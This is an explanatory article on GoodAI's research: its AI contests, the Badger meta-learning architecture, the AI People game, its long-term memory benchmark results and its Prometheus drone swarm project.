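Rosa promised to continue the gradual-learning round in 2018. GoodAI published only the secret tasks that at least one agent had solved and kept the rest for the repeat, which made it harder for outsiders to judge how difficult the unsolved tasks were. GoodAI's later summary, *General AI Challenge*, lists just two rounds, one on gradual learning and one on the race to build AI, so the repeat appears never to have taken place.

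### The Animal-AI Olympics

GoodAI's next contest was the 2019 Animal-AI Olympics, which it supported as a partner. Cambridge University and Imperial College London ran the contest with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. Hernández-Orallo, the adviser who had welcomed a test without vision, helped design this contest, which required agents to use vision.

*The Animal-AI Environment* (Beyret, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2019) describes a small simulated arena with walls, ramps, boxes and food. The agent is a sphere that can turn and roll forwards or backwards. It receives a camera image and its own speed, and earns reward by reaching food. The tests copy experiments on animals, such as finding food in a maze or going around a transparent barrier. Contestants could train their agents in any arenas they liked, but the organisers kept the tests secret.

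The 300 tests were divided equally among ten categories. GoodAI's *Animal olympics results* lists these as food, preferences, obstacles, avoidance, spatial reasoning, generalisation, internal models, object permanence, numerosity and causal reasoning. Object permanence means knowing that a thing still exists when it is out of sight. In the tests of internal models, the lights sometimes went out and the agent had to carry on without seeing.

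A team called Trrrrr won from a field of more than 60 entries, ahead of Ironbar and Sirius. The winners were far from mastering the tests. In delayed gratification, where the agent must pass up a small reward for a larger one later, the Animal-AI Olympics website lists a top score of 16 out of 30, by Trrrrr, and an average of 34% for the top ten teams.

Researchers later gave 40 of the tests to 59 children (*A little less conversation, a little more action, please*, 2024). *Articulated Animal AI* (2024) calls the contest results disappointing because even the best agents did significantly worse than a child in every category except food retrieval, internal models and numerosity.

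But the contest produced a winner and a score for each ability, unlike GoodAI's own first round. Its tests also stayed in use. In *The Animal-AI Environment*, Voudouris, Slater and colleagues (2023) ran newer agents on them, including the reinforcement-learning system Dreamer-v3.

### How much of the $5 million did GoodAI award?

The documented cash prizes in the General AI Challenge total $22,000, or 0.44% of the $5 million. The first round awarded $7,000 of the $50,000 on offer, and GoodAI's *Round results* shows another $15,000 for the round on the AI race.

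GoodAI may also have paid for some of the Animal-AI prizes. The pool began at $10,000, according to The Mac Observer's *Introducing the Animal-AI Olympics to Test AI Smarts*, and an organiser told Digital Trends that it reached $32,000 in total value. About a third of this was computing credit from Amazon. GoodAI's *Animal-AI Olympics, training environment released!* (2019) credits the increase to other sponsors and does not give the company's share. Even if GoodAI had paid for the whole pool, its total would be $54,000, or about 1% of the pledge.

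Rosa had planned to spread the money over many rounds, so a low total after two is not surprising in itself. It is unclear why GoodAI stopped there or whether it spent the rest of the prize fund on other research.

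## How does GoodAI's Badger architecture work, and what did it show?

Badger is GoodAI's design for an agent made of many small, identical modules that learn new tasks by exchanging messages. Under GoodAI's first plan, staff wrote some skills into an agent and designed lessons to teach it the rest. With Badger, they wanted a computer to search for the learning method.

In *BADGER* (2019), Rosa, Afanasjeva and colleagues called the work preliminary and said they were publishing it partly to recruit researchers. They named the architecture after the honey badger, which Rosa admired for solving problems far outside its usual surroundings.

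### Learning to learn

Meta-learning means training a system to learn new tasks quickly. Suppose the task is to guess a hidden number from 1 to 100, and the reply to each wrong guess is "higher" or "lower". The number changes with every game, so memorising an answer is useless. But training over thousands of games could produce a system that always guesses the middle of the remaining range, which finds the number in at most seven guesses.

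The outer loop is the slow search, over thousands of games, for a good way to guess. The inner loop is a single game, in which the system uses that method to find one number. The system also learns during the game, but it only has to remember the remaining range, so its weights can stay the same.

Some meta-learning systems also change their weights in the inner loop, but Badger changes only its memory. Guttenberg (2020) explained in *Task Representation for Badger* that this could in principle keep an agent from forgetting one task while it learns another. Meta-learning is much older than GoodAI, and Rosa and his colleagues cite a 1987 thesis on it by NNAISENSE's Jürgen Schmidhuber.

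### One policy, many memories

In Badger, an expert is one of many modules inside a single agent. All experts follow the same rules, the expert policy, which is usually a small neural network. Each has a memory of its own. (In ToyArchitecture, by contrast, each Expert learned its own set of patterns.)

At every step of the inner loop:

1. Each expert receives part of the agent's input, which may include feedback such as a reward or an error.
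2. It combines this with its memory and with messages from other experts.
3. It updates its memory and sends new messages. The experts may exchange several rounds of messages before the agent acts.
4. The outputs of some or all experts become the agent's action.

Rosa and colleagues describe all this in words, and the two formulas here restate their description. The first gives the update of expert *i*:

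(*h*ᵢ′, *m*ᵢ′) = *f*(*h*ᵢ, *x*ᵢ, *M*ᵢ; *θ*)

Here *h*ᵢ is the expert's memory, *x*ᵢ its input and *M*ᵢ the messages it receives. The expert policy *f*, with weights *θ*, outputs the expert's new memory, *h*ᵢ′, and the message it sends, *m*ᵢ′. Every expert uses the same *θ*, which stays fixed throughout the inner loop.

The outer loop looks for the weights that make the agent adapt best:

choose *θ* to minimise the average, over many tasks *T*, of Σₜ *w*ₜ × *E*(*T*, *t*; *θ*)

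*E* is the agent's error at step *t* of task *T*, and *w*ₜ sets how much that step counts. The agent can explore freely until the last step if only that step counts, but it has to improve quickly if every step does.

GoodAI insisted that the experts share one policy, or at most a few, because a single small network does not have room for the solutions to many tasks. The outer loop should therefore have to find general rules about how to communicate and learn. The experts would then work out each task's solution among themselves and store it in their memories. If every expert had its own weights, the outer loop would probably store ready-made solutions in them instead.

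### The guessing game by hand

GoodAI's main test was a guessing game in which the agent has to find several hidden numbers at once. *Trainability of Badger* (Šimánek, 2020) describes a version in which the only feedback is the mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between the guesses and the hidden numbers.

Suppose that experts A, B and C each guess one number, and that only A receives the error. The hidden numbers are 5, 2 and −1. (The numbers and the method are illustrative, not taken from GoodAI's experiments.) When one expert raises its guess from 0 to 1 and the others stay at 0, the squared difference between its guess and its hidden number *a* changes from *a*² to (*a* − 1)². The error is the mean of the three squared differences, so it changes by *d* = (1 − 2*a*)/3, which gives *a* = (1 − 3*d*)/2.

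| Step | Guesses of A, B and C | Error | What the experts can work out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 10 | Nothing yet |
| 2 | 1, 0, 0 | 7 | A's number is 5 |
| 3 | 0, 1, 0 | 9 | B's number is 2 |
| 4 | 0, 0, 1 | 11 | C's number is −1 |
| 5 | 5, 2, −1 | 0 | All three are right |

B and C can do this only if A sends them the error at each step and they remember the earlier errors. The experts also have to take turns. If all three raise their guesses to 1 together, the error falls to 7, as it did when A moved alone. They could then work out only that the three numbers average 2, and guessing 2 for all of them leaves an error of 6.

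### Why identical experts must become different

Experts with the same weights, the same starting memory and the same input do the same thing at every step, so they can never take turns. GoodAI tried to make them differ by giving them random starting memories, different inputs or identifying labels.

Even so, training was slow. Šimánek found that the error typically stayed flat for long periods and then dropped suddenly. At first the agent guessed zero for every number. Then it guessed a different value, still the same for every number, before learning the numbers one by one.

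He also measured how much one expert's memory revealed about another's. This stayed level for a while and then fell, which he took as evidence that the experts had to become more diverse before the agent could improve. Giving each expert a different weight in the agent's output removed the first flat period, but it imposed the differences, and GoodAI wanted the experts to learn them.

### What the agents learned

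Rosa and colleagues first trained an agent of three experts with fixed connections, only one of which received the error. When only the guess at step 20 counted, the agent swung its guesses back and forth and reached the targets then. When it had to be right as soon as possible, it moved quickly to the targets and stayed there. The outer loop had therefore found a different search method for each goal, and in both cases the experts that didn't receive the error had to rely on messages. This is good evidence that an agent with fixed weights can learn through communication, at least in a very small case.

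In another test, GoodAI tried to train an agent to copy its inputs and also gave it a hot-or-cold signal. Instead of copying them, the agent learned to search using the signal, with a more general method similar to triangulation.

A more flexible version used attention, a calculation that lets a network choose which pieces of information to connect. Each number to guess had an address, and each expert used attention to decide where to send its value. To add another number, the researchers only had to add another address. They trained this agent in four stages, counted in batches of training examples:

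| Stage | Numbers to guess | Conditions | Batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | Addresses change every 2,000 batches | 10,000 |
| 2 | 3 | New random addresses every time | About 140,000 |
| 3 | 6 | New random addresses every time | 50,000 |
| 4 | 3 to 6 | Between 5 and 40 experts, chosen at random | 100,000 |

After the second stage, the agent did best when given three numbers but still beat chance with other amounts. After the fourth, it also did well with fewer than three and kept some of its ability with up to ten, even though it had never seen more than six. Its performance fell as the count rose.

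Without the first stage, the agent got stuck guessing the average for every number, like the 2, 2, 2 in the example. If that stage was too short, the agent could get stuck again later. So GoodAI still needed a hand-designed curriculum, this time to make the outer loop work.

### Can a Badger agent grow without retraining?

Adding units to an ordinary network usually requires retraining it, because the new connections need weights. A Badger agent can grow by copying an existing expert, because all experts use the same policy. If each expert can remember 50 numbers, for instance, 10 experts can remember 500 and 100 experts can remember 5,000, all with the same weights. GoodAI hoped an agent would use the extra memory to learn more.

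Rosa and colleagues reported that on one task related to the guessing game, the agent's final performance kept improving as they added experts, even beyond the number used in training. But Šimánek found that in the guessing game itself, each new expert contributed less new information, and beyond a certain number, more experts only slowed training.

In the clearest demonstration, *Benefits of modular approach*, Vítků (2020) put one expert in charge of each segment of a simulated robot arm. In his first experiment, the experts shared one policy but could not communicate. They did worse on the robot used in training than either one large network or separate networks for each segment, but unlike those networks, they could control robots of other sizes without retraining.

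He then let the experts exchange messages and gave branching robots several targets at once. A policy trained on robots with 8 segments still performed "reasonably well" on robots with 30 if each expert exchanged messages only with its neighbours along the robot's body. When every expert received messages from all the others, the goals of different branches got mixed up. The task was still to reach for targets, so the experiment shows that a policy can carry over to a larger body but gives little evidence about learning a new kind of task.

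### GoodAI's own doubts

Rosa and colleagues wrote that all their prototypes solved toy tasks, and that the largest had about 100 experts. They thought their trained policies would most likely not work outside those tasks. This is the most serious limitation, because they had introduced the shared policy to get general rules. Šimánek confirmed a few months later that GoodAI was still training each policy for one task.

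The tasks were also a weak test of communication. GoodAI's *Internal Badger workshop summary* says that a handwritten policy could solve the tasks in use at the time without messages between experts. This does not apply to the game in which only one expert receives the error, but it makes the other results harder to interpret.

Another worry was that each step of the outer loop requires a whole inner loop, with all its messages, which could multiply the computation by 100 to 1,000. GoodAI replied that all meta-learning has this problem, and that using 1,000 times the computation once would be worthwhile if it reduced the computation for everyone's later training by 5%. With models of equal size, the savings would equal the initial computation after 20,000 training runs (1,000 ÷ 0.05). That is plausible for a method that everyone uses, but only if the learned policy is general, and GoodAI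 did not have such a policy.

The search for a good expert might also be too hard. GoodAI replied that waiting for similar modules to emerge inside one very large network could take even more computation. This was a reasonable guess in 2019, but it is less convincing now that developers have trained very large language models that can learn from examples without changing their weights.

Maciej M., a reader of Rosa's announcement, objected that Badger resembled blackboard systems, an older design in which separate programs solve a problem by reading and writing in a shared workspace. Rosa answered that people had designed the coordination in those systems by hand, whereas Badger would learn it. Maciej M. replied that somebody still had to specify what Badger should optimise. Rosa agreed that the outer loop needed a goal, namely fast adaptation to new tasks, but hoped the experts would learn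 to set further goals themselves.

### What became of the next steps?

The 2019 paper ends with a long list of work still to do. In its research roadmap, GoodAI (2021) described several versions of Badger and restated many of the original aims. Later results met only some of them:

| Promised in 2019 | What followed | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Try different connections between experts | Robot arms with several communication patterns | Yes |
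| Measure communication between experts | Šimánek's analysis of the guessing game | Partly |
| Write an expert policy by hand | A line of research called Manual Badger | Started |
| Build networks of thousands of experts | A simulation with up to 100,000 simple agents | In size only |
| Test Badger on standard datasets | Tests of related methods, without a full Badger agent | No |
| Show gradual learning | Still a goal in 2021 | No |
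| Show that an agent can improve its own learning | Still a goal in 2021 | No |

GoodAI's web page *Badger Architecture* shows the simulation, in which 5,000 agents gather food and form groups. It can run 100,000 agents at more than 30 steps per second, but it does not show thousands of experts solving an unfamiliar task as one agent. The attention version would have been hard to make that large. GoodAI noted that the computation it needed grew with the square of the number of experts, so ten times as many experts would need about 100 times as much.

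Guttenberg tested an assumption behind the whole design, that a network with fixed weights can hold the solution to a new task in its changing internal values. A layer of 1,000 units has only 1,000 such values, but about a million weighted connections to another layer of the same size. He fixed a network's weights and searched for 64 numbers that would make it perform a given task. This worked badly with random weights. When he first trained the network to produce as many different behaviours as possible, its score for balancing a pole rose from 15 to 120 out of 200. The trained network still scored well below the best known results on four simple control tasks, and the method did not extend to Atari games.

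Lack of space was probably not the main problem, because a list of 3 numbers worked about as well as a list of 64 on a simulated walking task. Guttenberg concluded that each network had random blind spots, and suggested dividing the work among several smaller modules. That would fit Badger, but he had not yet tested the idea.

Other researchers applied Badger's ideas to training neural networks. Šimánek, Vašata and Kordík (2022), in *Learning to Optimize with Dynamic Mode Decomposition*, used many copies of a small LSTM, each adjusting one weight of another network. Like Badger's experts, the copies shared weights but had separate memories. Unlike the experts, they exchanged no messages, because learning to communicate "can be very time-consuming and difficult". Instead, each received a summary of how the whole training process was going. The method worked much better on unfamiliar networks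 and datasets than the version without the summary.

In *A Simple Guard for Learned Optimizers*, Vítků, Prémont-Schwarz and Feyereisl (2022) found that learned training methods often beat handwritten ones at first, but after about 1,000 steps they stopped improving or made things worse. They solved this by running a learned and a standard method side by side and keeping whichever result had the lower error. A finished Badger agent was supposed to keep learning in its inner loop indefinitely, so it would have needed either a similar safeguard or a much more stable learned method.

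GoodAI also considered work by Louis Kirsch and Schmidhuber closely related to Badger. Their networks are made of LSTMs that share weights, exchange messages and learn while those weights stay fixed. Rosa had planned a round of the General AI Challenge on Badger, but the contest stopped after two rounds.

### Messages that spread by themselves

In *Bootstrapping of memetic from genetic evolution via inter-agent selection pressures*, Guttenberg and Rosa (2021) asked whether a group of agents could develop something like culture. The biologist Richard Dawkins used "meme" to mean an idea that spreads because people copy it. If useful messages spread the same way, a group could adapt faster than its networks evolved.

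Agents sat on a grid of 32 by 32 squares. Each was a small neural network that received messages from its 24 nearest neighbours, chose one to attend to and sent out its own message. Occasionally, an agent promoted a neighbour, usually one whose messages it had often chosen. The promoted agent then copied itself into an adjacent square, with small random changes to its weights. Unlike Badger's original experts, these agents could all have different weights.

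With this kind of selection, some messages spread to hundreds of agents. In three runs, the most common message reached 446 to 496 copies, and 16 to 43 messages reached more than 40 copies. When the agents promoted neighbours at random, no message exceeded 81 copies in any of three runs. This difference is strong evidence that agents have to influence one another's reproduction for messages to spread widely in this system. In one simulation of about 300,000 steps, new messages kept appearing and replacing old ones.

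Guttenberg and Rosa then also gave the agents the task of controlling a simulated two-legged walker. Stronger selection for walking produced better walkers, as expected. Stronger selection for popular messages made almost no difference to how well the walkers walked.

Messages had little chance to help in this experiment. The messages an agent remembered could affect how it walked, but its walking could not affect the messages it sent, so agents could not report what had worked. There was also no need to adapt quickly, because the task never changed, and nothing to coordinate, because each agent walked alone. Guttenberg and Rosa identified all three problems themselves. The result does not rule out that agents could learn useful skills from one another, but GoodAI did not observe them doing so.

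### Similar ideas in today's systems

Badger's experts all have the same weights and differ only in the contents of their memory. A mixture-of-experts network instead contains several subnetworks with different weights, and a learned router sends each piece of input to a few of them. This lets the whole network store more without running all of it every time. Both designs can suffer from a lack of diversity, because the router may keep sending input to the same few subnetworks and Badger's experts may all behave alike.

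In-context learning is closer to Badger. A large language model can pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt without changing its weights. Its training corresponds to the outer loop, and reading the prompt corresponds to the inner loop. The model also applies the same weights at every position in the text, keeps separate internal values for each position and passes information between positions by attention. But developers normally train it first to predict text, without directly rewarding fast adaptation. Badger's attention version borrowed from the transformer, the 2017 design behind most language models, so the similarity partly comes from a common source.

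Multi-agent systems built from language models superficially resemble Badger. Several copies of one model can work on a problem together, each with its own instructions and record of the work so far, and a developer can add more copies without retraining. The copies usually communicate in ordinary language, and people often decide which copy does what, whereas GoodAI wanted the outer loop to discover both the messages and the division of labour. The similarities are not evidence that Badger influenced these later systems.

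### The Badger seminar and the ICLR workshop

GoodAI also tried to build a research community around Badger. According to GoodAI, more than 60 people took part in its first workshop on meta-learning and multi-agent learning, in August 2020. From 26 to 30 July 2021, it held a seminar in Prague and online with its staff, grant recipients and other specialists. GoodAI's *Badger Seminar Summer 2021 Summary* (2021) shows that basic questions were still open. One group asked whether a society of modules could learn anything that a single large network could not. Another asked how an agent could keep learning when nothing marked the end of one task and the start of the next, a difficulty GoodAI had built into its 2017 contest. Three of the six groups on the first day did not propose a hypothesis to test.

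On 29 April 2022, GoodAI, Google Research and the University of Chemistry and Technology in Prague held a workshop on collective learning at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. ICLR's *From Cells to Societies* (2022) describes the workshop's aim as applying what is known about how natural systems learn, from cells to societies, to artificial ones. The speakers included the biologist Michael Levin, who described how simple cells cooperate to build a body, and the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang, who suggested teaching artificial creatures through social contact, as people teach children.

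Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google gave a talk on intelligence as a social phenomenon. According to GoodAI's *Building for Intelligence* (2022), he reported that Google's language model LaMDA had passed the Sally-Anne test, which checks whether a child understands that another person can hold a false belief. GoodAI's notes call this "super impressive" and add that it suggests language models alone might be enough to achieve AGI.

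## Why did GoodAI turn to language models, games and drones?

By the time of that workshop, GoodAI was already building a game whose characters ran on a large language model (LLM). Rosa told Kabát (2024), in *Games Might Filter Out the Need to Try Everything in Real Life*, that he had doubted deep learning would lead to general AI, even after OpenAI's GPT-2. GPT-3, released in 2020, changed his mind because it could generalise beyond its training data. He also had little reason to rely on Badger, which he called in *Marek Rosa* a good framework that "hasn't reaped practical results yet".

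Rosa told Kabát that GoodAI then shifted its focus entirely, but the two lines of work overlapped for at least a year. In *AI People*, Rosa (2024) wrote that the decision to use LLM-driven characters came about three years earlier, so around 2021. GoodAI published its paper on spreading messages in October 2021 and finished some EU-funded game research a year later. GoodAI's *Review of 2022 & Plans for 2023* (2023) lists the game as the focus for the coming year.

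Money probably influenced how GoodAI used language models. In GoodAI's 2022 conference talk *The Future of AI in Games*, Rosa cited estimates that GPT-3 had cost $10 million to $20 million to train, one to two times his initial investment in GoodAI. GoodAI could not spend that much, but it could pay to use GPT-3 or fine-tune a free model (train it a little further for its own purpose).

Rosa knew that these models fell short of general AI. They had no memory of earlier conversations and did not improve with practice. He saw this as an opportunity for GoodAI, which could add the missing abilities to a model that someone else had trained.

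### AI People

Rosa said he started with a game because he wanted to solve specific problems instead of doing abstract research, and mistakes in a game do less harm than in a car. If a character does something stupid, the player thinks the game is broken, but nobody is put in danger. Developers can also work around a model's weaknesses because they control everything in the game world. He argued that a useful game character needs the same abilities as a general assistant, so the game would be a step towards general AI. He also said the choice was "partially a business decision" but mainly a matter of curiosity.

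In AI People, the player creates scenarios and acts them out with about five computer-controlled characters. Each is an LLM agent, a language model set up to pursue a goal over many steps. As Rosa described it, the game runs a loop:

1. It writes a prompt that describes the scene, the characters, their biographies and any relevant memories.
2. The language model continues the text with what the character does or says next.
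3. The game turns this text into an action it can carry out, such as picking up an object.
4. If the action fails, the game sends the error back to the model for a correction.
5. It stores new memories for later prompts.

Another component, the AI Director, steers the characters towards a coherent plot.

This worked unevenly in Rosa's 2022 demonstrations. In one, the player asked a merchant for a sunflower. The merchant had none and asked another character for a seed. A farmer planted it and fetched water from a well, and the merchant delivered the flower. GoodAI had not scripted these steps. In another demonstration, a character called Petra agreed to hand over a gold ingot but threw a pot of honey at the player instead. When the player protested, she picked up the honey and threw it again. The model could write plausible dialogue about the ingot but did not reliably connect that dialogue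 to the object in the game.

Rosa also suggested in the 2022 talk that consciousness might not be hard to achieve, because the game could feed a character's predicted thoughts into its next prompt. This loop lets a character continue a train of thought, but it doesn't show that the character feels anything. By 2024, he was telling players that the characters' "experience" was not like a human's, although he still wanted them to seem sentient.

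GoodAI released an early version on 19 September 2024 (*AI People Alpha Officially Released!*, 2024). Running the model was expensive. In 2022, Rosa had estimated that it would cost $1 per player per hour, which he considered unreasonable. GoodAI charged $10 a month for a fixed number of credits and hoped to offer a one-off price once the model could run on the player's own computer. The company let people in gradually from a waiting list and warned them that the release was essentially a proof of concept, with few challenges and no final goal.

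Sessions lasted at most ten minutes, so agents had little use for long-term memory, the feature GoodAI was researching most seriously. The company planned sessions lasting days to show the benefits of long-term memory. Rosa announced smaller improvements that December, such as adjustable game speed.

The game was open for just over seven months. GoodAI's *AI People* (2025) gave players a week's notice that the game would close on 30 April 2025. GoodAI's *AI People Entered the Closed Phase* (2025) confirmed the closure "for an indefinite period", offered full refunds and said the project was "very much alive". GoodAI said it wanted to reflect on feedback and make the game more engaging and meaningful. It did not describe the feedback or give the number of players, so the reception is hard to judge. A company with many satisfied subscribers would probably have kept the old version running while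 it built a new one, unless the servers cost more than the subscriptions brought in.

In *My review of 2025 & Plans for 2026*, Rosa (2026) planned to restart work on AI characters that year. The characters he previewed in April 2026, for Space Engineers 2, used behaviour trees, which are decision charts that programmers write in advance. AI People was meant to replace this kind of technology, and at its launch Rosa had predicted that in a few years nobody would want scripted characters. One of his blog readers pointed out the obstacle, which is that a language model inside every character would need a data-centre chip in every player's home. The headlines of Rosa's posts from August to October 2026 mention more work on Space Engineers characters but no reopening of AI People.

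### Why a language model forgets

A language model's weights stay fixed during a conversation, so it can use earlier messages only if they are in its prompt. The context window is the maximum number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the prompt can hold. When a conversation outgrows the window, the software usually drops the oldest part, and the model can no longer use it. In Rosa's early game prototypes, a character could lose track of its own personality once newer text had filled the window.

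A larger context window postpones the problem, but the model may still use the text poorly, for instance by confusing an old instruction with the one that replaced it.

GoodAI's memory agent keeps the conversation outside the model and retrieves the parts it needs. *Beyond Prompts* (Castillo-Bolado, Davidson and colleagues, 2024) describes two stores. One is a vector database, which represents each piece of text as a list of numbers so that software can find passages with similar meanings. When a message arrives, the agent writes several search queries and adds the best matches to the prompt, leaving out anything already there. The other is a scratchpad, a short structured note that always stays in the prompt and that the agent updates after answering if necessary.

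A shopping list shows why both are useful. Suppose a user asks for two tubes of toothpaste, later adds a third and then removes one. A search for "toothpaste" may find all three messages, but the model still has to put them in order and work out the total. If the agent has kept the current total on its scratchpad, it can read off the answer, two.

GoodAI also built these ideas into Charlie Mnemonic, a personal assistant.

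### The LTM Benchmark

GoodAI released the LTM Benchmark, a test of long-term memory, in February 2024 to measure such agents. Its software held a single long conversation with the agent and switched constantly between tasks, whereas most tests at the time gave a model one long prompt and one question. It might add toothpaste to a shopping list, ask the agent to call the user Liam, tell a joke and then change the list again. Much later, it would ask what was on the list. Messages from one task served as distractions for the others, and if there were too few of these messages, the software added trivia questions. It could also simulate hours passing, for a task in which the agent had to recall which joke it had heard at a certain time.

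There were 11 kinds of task. Besides those already mentioned, the agent had to give directions through a fictional town, interpret cryptic messages about a secret meeting, add a quotation to a specified later reply, and behave sensibly in a restaurant when the waiter brought the wrong dish. GoodAI ran each task three times and averaged the results into a score from 0 to 1, so the maximum total was 11. The researchers also varied the memory span, the stretch of conversation over which they spread the information for one task. A model with a 128,000-token window could read only about a quarter of a 500,000-token span at once.

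These are some of the scores that Castillo-Bolado and colleagues report:

| Model | Window (tokens) | Tasks in isolation | Span of 2,000* | Span of 120,000 | Span of 200,000 | Span of 500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 8,000 | 8.2 | 1.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Llama 3 70B with GoodAI's memory | 8,000 | 8.4 | 6.9 | 4.7 | 5.6 | 4.8 |
| GPT-4 turbo | 128,000 | 7.9 | 6.6 | 5.8 | 3.9 | 1.0 |
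| GPT-4 turbo with GoodAI's memory | 16,384 | 9.2 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 3.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 200,000 | 8.3 | 7.8 | 7.4 | 5.1 | 3.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus with GoodAI's memory | 16,384 | 8.7 | 7.5 | 5.7 | 6.4 | 4.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1,000,000 | 7.4 | 6.5 | 7.0 | 7.7 | 6.1 |

*Out of 10, because GoodAI left out one task that was too long.

Llama 3's score fell from 8.2 to 1.9 when GoodAI mixed the tasks. This is the best evidence that switching tasks is hard in itself, because a span of 2,000 tokens fits easily inside the model's context window. But GPT-3.5 turbo and one version of the open model Mixtral scored slightly higher on the mixed tasks.

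The memory system helped once the information no longer fitted in the window. At the longest span, the small model GPT-4o-mini scored 4.7 with GoodAI's system and 1.4 alone. With the rival systems MemoryBank and MemGPT, it scored 3.6 and 2.0. When everything did fit, adding memory could lower scores. At a span of 120,000, Claude 3 Opus scored 7.4 without it and 5.7 with it. Gemini, with the largest window and no added memory, scored highest at the two longest spans. The paper's claim that small windows with memory match or beat larger ones is therefore too broad.

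Three runs per task is a small sample, and GoodAI had designed both the test and one of the competing agents. The automatic marking made mistakes, such as confusing dishes the agent had discussed with those it had ordered. A one-point gap between two models may mean little, though the largest gaps are too wide to explain this way.

Cost was a stronger argument for memory in 2024. According to GoodAI's *Long-Term Memory*, agents with an 8,000-token context window did 13% better than GPT-4 turbo on an early version of the test, at less than 16% of the cost.

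These models are now several generations old, and newer agents can search files and run code. BestHub's *Does OpenClaw Remember You?* summarises ATM-Bench, a later test that requires an agent to combine personal records such as photographs. On its hard version, four specialised memory systems scored below 20%, while two general-purpose agents, OpenAI's Codex and Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, scored 39.7% and 33.8%. The tests are too different to compare scores directly, and current models are newer than those tested. But the results suggest that general agents have overtaken separate memory systems like GoodAI's, and that long-term memory remained difficult for both.

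### From characters to drones

Drones let GoodAI's agents act in the physical world as well as in a game. According to GoodAI, a small team was working on drone operations by June 2023, and two months later the company showed an LLM agent learning to control a quadcopter. GoodAI also developed Groundstation, software for managing fleets of drones, which the South African Civil Aviation Authority approved for remote operations in December 2024.

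The more ambitious project is Prometheus, a planned swarm of drones that can work in buildings and tunnels without a pilot, satellite positioning or a radio link. Rosa (2025) announced it that November in *Prometheus*. Four engineers had spent four months building two prototype drones and a separate prototype charging dock. The drones could take off, land, avoid obstacles, and find the dock to recharge. To fly indoors, they used SLAM (simultaneous localisation and mapping), which let each drone map its surroundings while working out its position on the map.

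In reply to a reader, Rosa explained that the drone turns its camera images into a text description and sends this to the language model with the goal. The model returns a command such as "take off", "rotate" or "move to this position". Separate software on the drone carries out the command, so the model does not control the motors directly. AI People uses almost the same loop, but in a game world instead of a real room.

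Another reader asked how a drone that relied on a model in the cloud could work without a signal. Rosa replied that GoodAI was working on a smaller model that would run on the drone itself. The prototype therefore did not yet have the "No signal" capability advertised in the announcement's headline.

In April 2026, GoodAI (2026) showed a drone navigating a simulation of its offices built from a laser scan. Days later, in GoodAI's *Prometheus* (2026), a real drone flew in through a window, passed through smoke and narrow corridors, and came out again. People directed it with a few mouse clicks, so the flight was good evidence that the drone could navigate, but not that an LLM could understand a mission. In June, GoodAI (2026) announced a second prototype, V2, that "flies, explores, and scans on its own" without a signal, but did not mention a language model.

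The product page, GoodAI's *Prometheus*, describes an onboard model in the present tense, but its roadmap makes this the last of three phases. Its video of drones helping firefighters carries the label "AI Generated". The page and the announcements together support this division:

| Ability | What GoodAI has shown | What it plans |
|---|---|---|
| Flying indoors | Prototypes that fly without a pilot or satellite positioning | Longer flights, and better handling of glass and heavy smoke |
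| Following instructions in ordinary language | A model in the cloud that controls one real drone | A model on board every drone |
| Working as a swarm | Several drones in simulation | Drones that share maps and divide up work in real buildings |
| Helping firefighters | A company test with smoke | Missions that start with a spoken order |

### GoodAI Swarm Robotics

In November 2025, Rosa decided to turn Prometheus into a separate business, GoodAI Swarm Robotics. It would sell complete systems and might license its software to other drone makers. He was looking for a founding chief executive who could raise a first round of investment, and also for fire brigades and industrial firms to try the drones.

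His review of 2025 listed pilots as "starting", but in June 2026 GoodAI was still looking for partners. It also asks for seed investors on its product page, which does not name a chief executive, a customer or a completed pilot.

GoodAI intends its drones for search and rescue, industrial inspection, the security of critical infrastructure, and defence. It calls the technology dual-use "by design" and plans to begin with civilian work, but is open to defence uses that fit European security and democratic values. The company once ran a contest on the dangers of an AI race, but it argues that someone will build such drones anyway, so it is better that a European company does.

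GoodAI has a competitor in its own city. Týden.cz's *Budoucnost záchranných misí* (2026) reports that the company Fly4Future and the Czech Technical University built a drone that also accepts instructions in ordinary language and flies without satellite positioning. Their team won the search-and-rescue task in a 14-month contest run by SPRIND, a German federal innovation agency, which gave each finalist €500,000. An Austrian team won overall. The contest results are stronger evidence than GoodAI's own videos because outsiders set the tasks and did the judging.

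### What survived from the earlier research?

GoodAI still aims, as it did in 2016, to build agents that gradually accumulate skills and improve themselves. Its memory agents, like Badger, adapt by changing what they remember while the network's weights stay fixed. Its work on drones that share maps and divide work continues its interest in many simple agents acting together.

GoodAI stopped searching for a new learning method. Its engineers designed the memory agents' procedures by hand instead of leaving them to an outer loop, and most of the agents' ability came from a language model that another company had trained. GoodAI no longer needed a School for AI to teach basic skills, because the model already had many of them. Rosa's team gained working products this way, but gave up the part of its programme that might have produced a different route to general AI.

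GoodAI's website now names only four people, though it may not list everyone: Rosa, the chief operating officer Olga Afanasjeva, and two senior researchers, Jaroslav Vítků and Petr Hlubuček. Rosa says GoodAI and Keen Software House have more than 100 people in total, and in 2025 he began to merge the two companies' structures. Both researchers now work on Prometheus, and Vítků previously worked on ToyArchitecture and Badger.

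## What did NNAISENSE's researchers invent?

Like GoodAI, Schmidhuber wanted a machine that learns gradually, as a child does. In 2018 he told Bloomberg Businessweek that people would soon be able to teach a small robot to assemble a smartphone by talking to it and showing it how. He thought his team already had many of the pieces it needed.

His proposal for such a learner was a single recurrent network that stores every skill. It deals with a new task as follows:

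1. A copy of the network learns the task, reusing older skills where they help. The copy may forget some of its other skills in the process.
2. The original network trains on recordings of the copy performing the new skill, mixed with recordings of older skills that are worth keeping.
3. The original also trains on recordings of failed attempts, which teach it to predict the results of its actions.

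Schmidhuber expected similar skills to share parts of the network, since one network has to hold them all, and expected this sharing to speed up later learning. The recordings of older skills should protect against forgetting. The sharing is less certain, because a network with enough room could store two similar skills separately, and then learning the first would do little to make the second easier.

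NNAISENSE's researchers are best known for work on narrower problems in control and machine learning, which did not test this idea. Some of that work is hard to credit to the company alone because Schmidhuber, according to CERN, was both its chief scientist and the scientific director of IDSIA. LSTM and PowerPlay are older than NNAISENSE. The company produced Bayesian Flow Networks, a generative model, and the controller that won the Learning to Run contest. Schmidhuber helped develop upside-down reinforcement learning while he held both posts, so NNAISENSE and IDSIA share credit for it.

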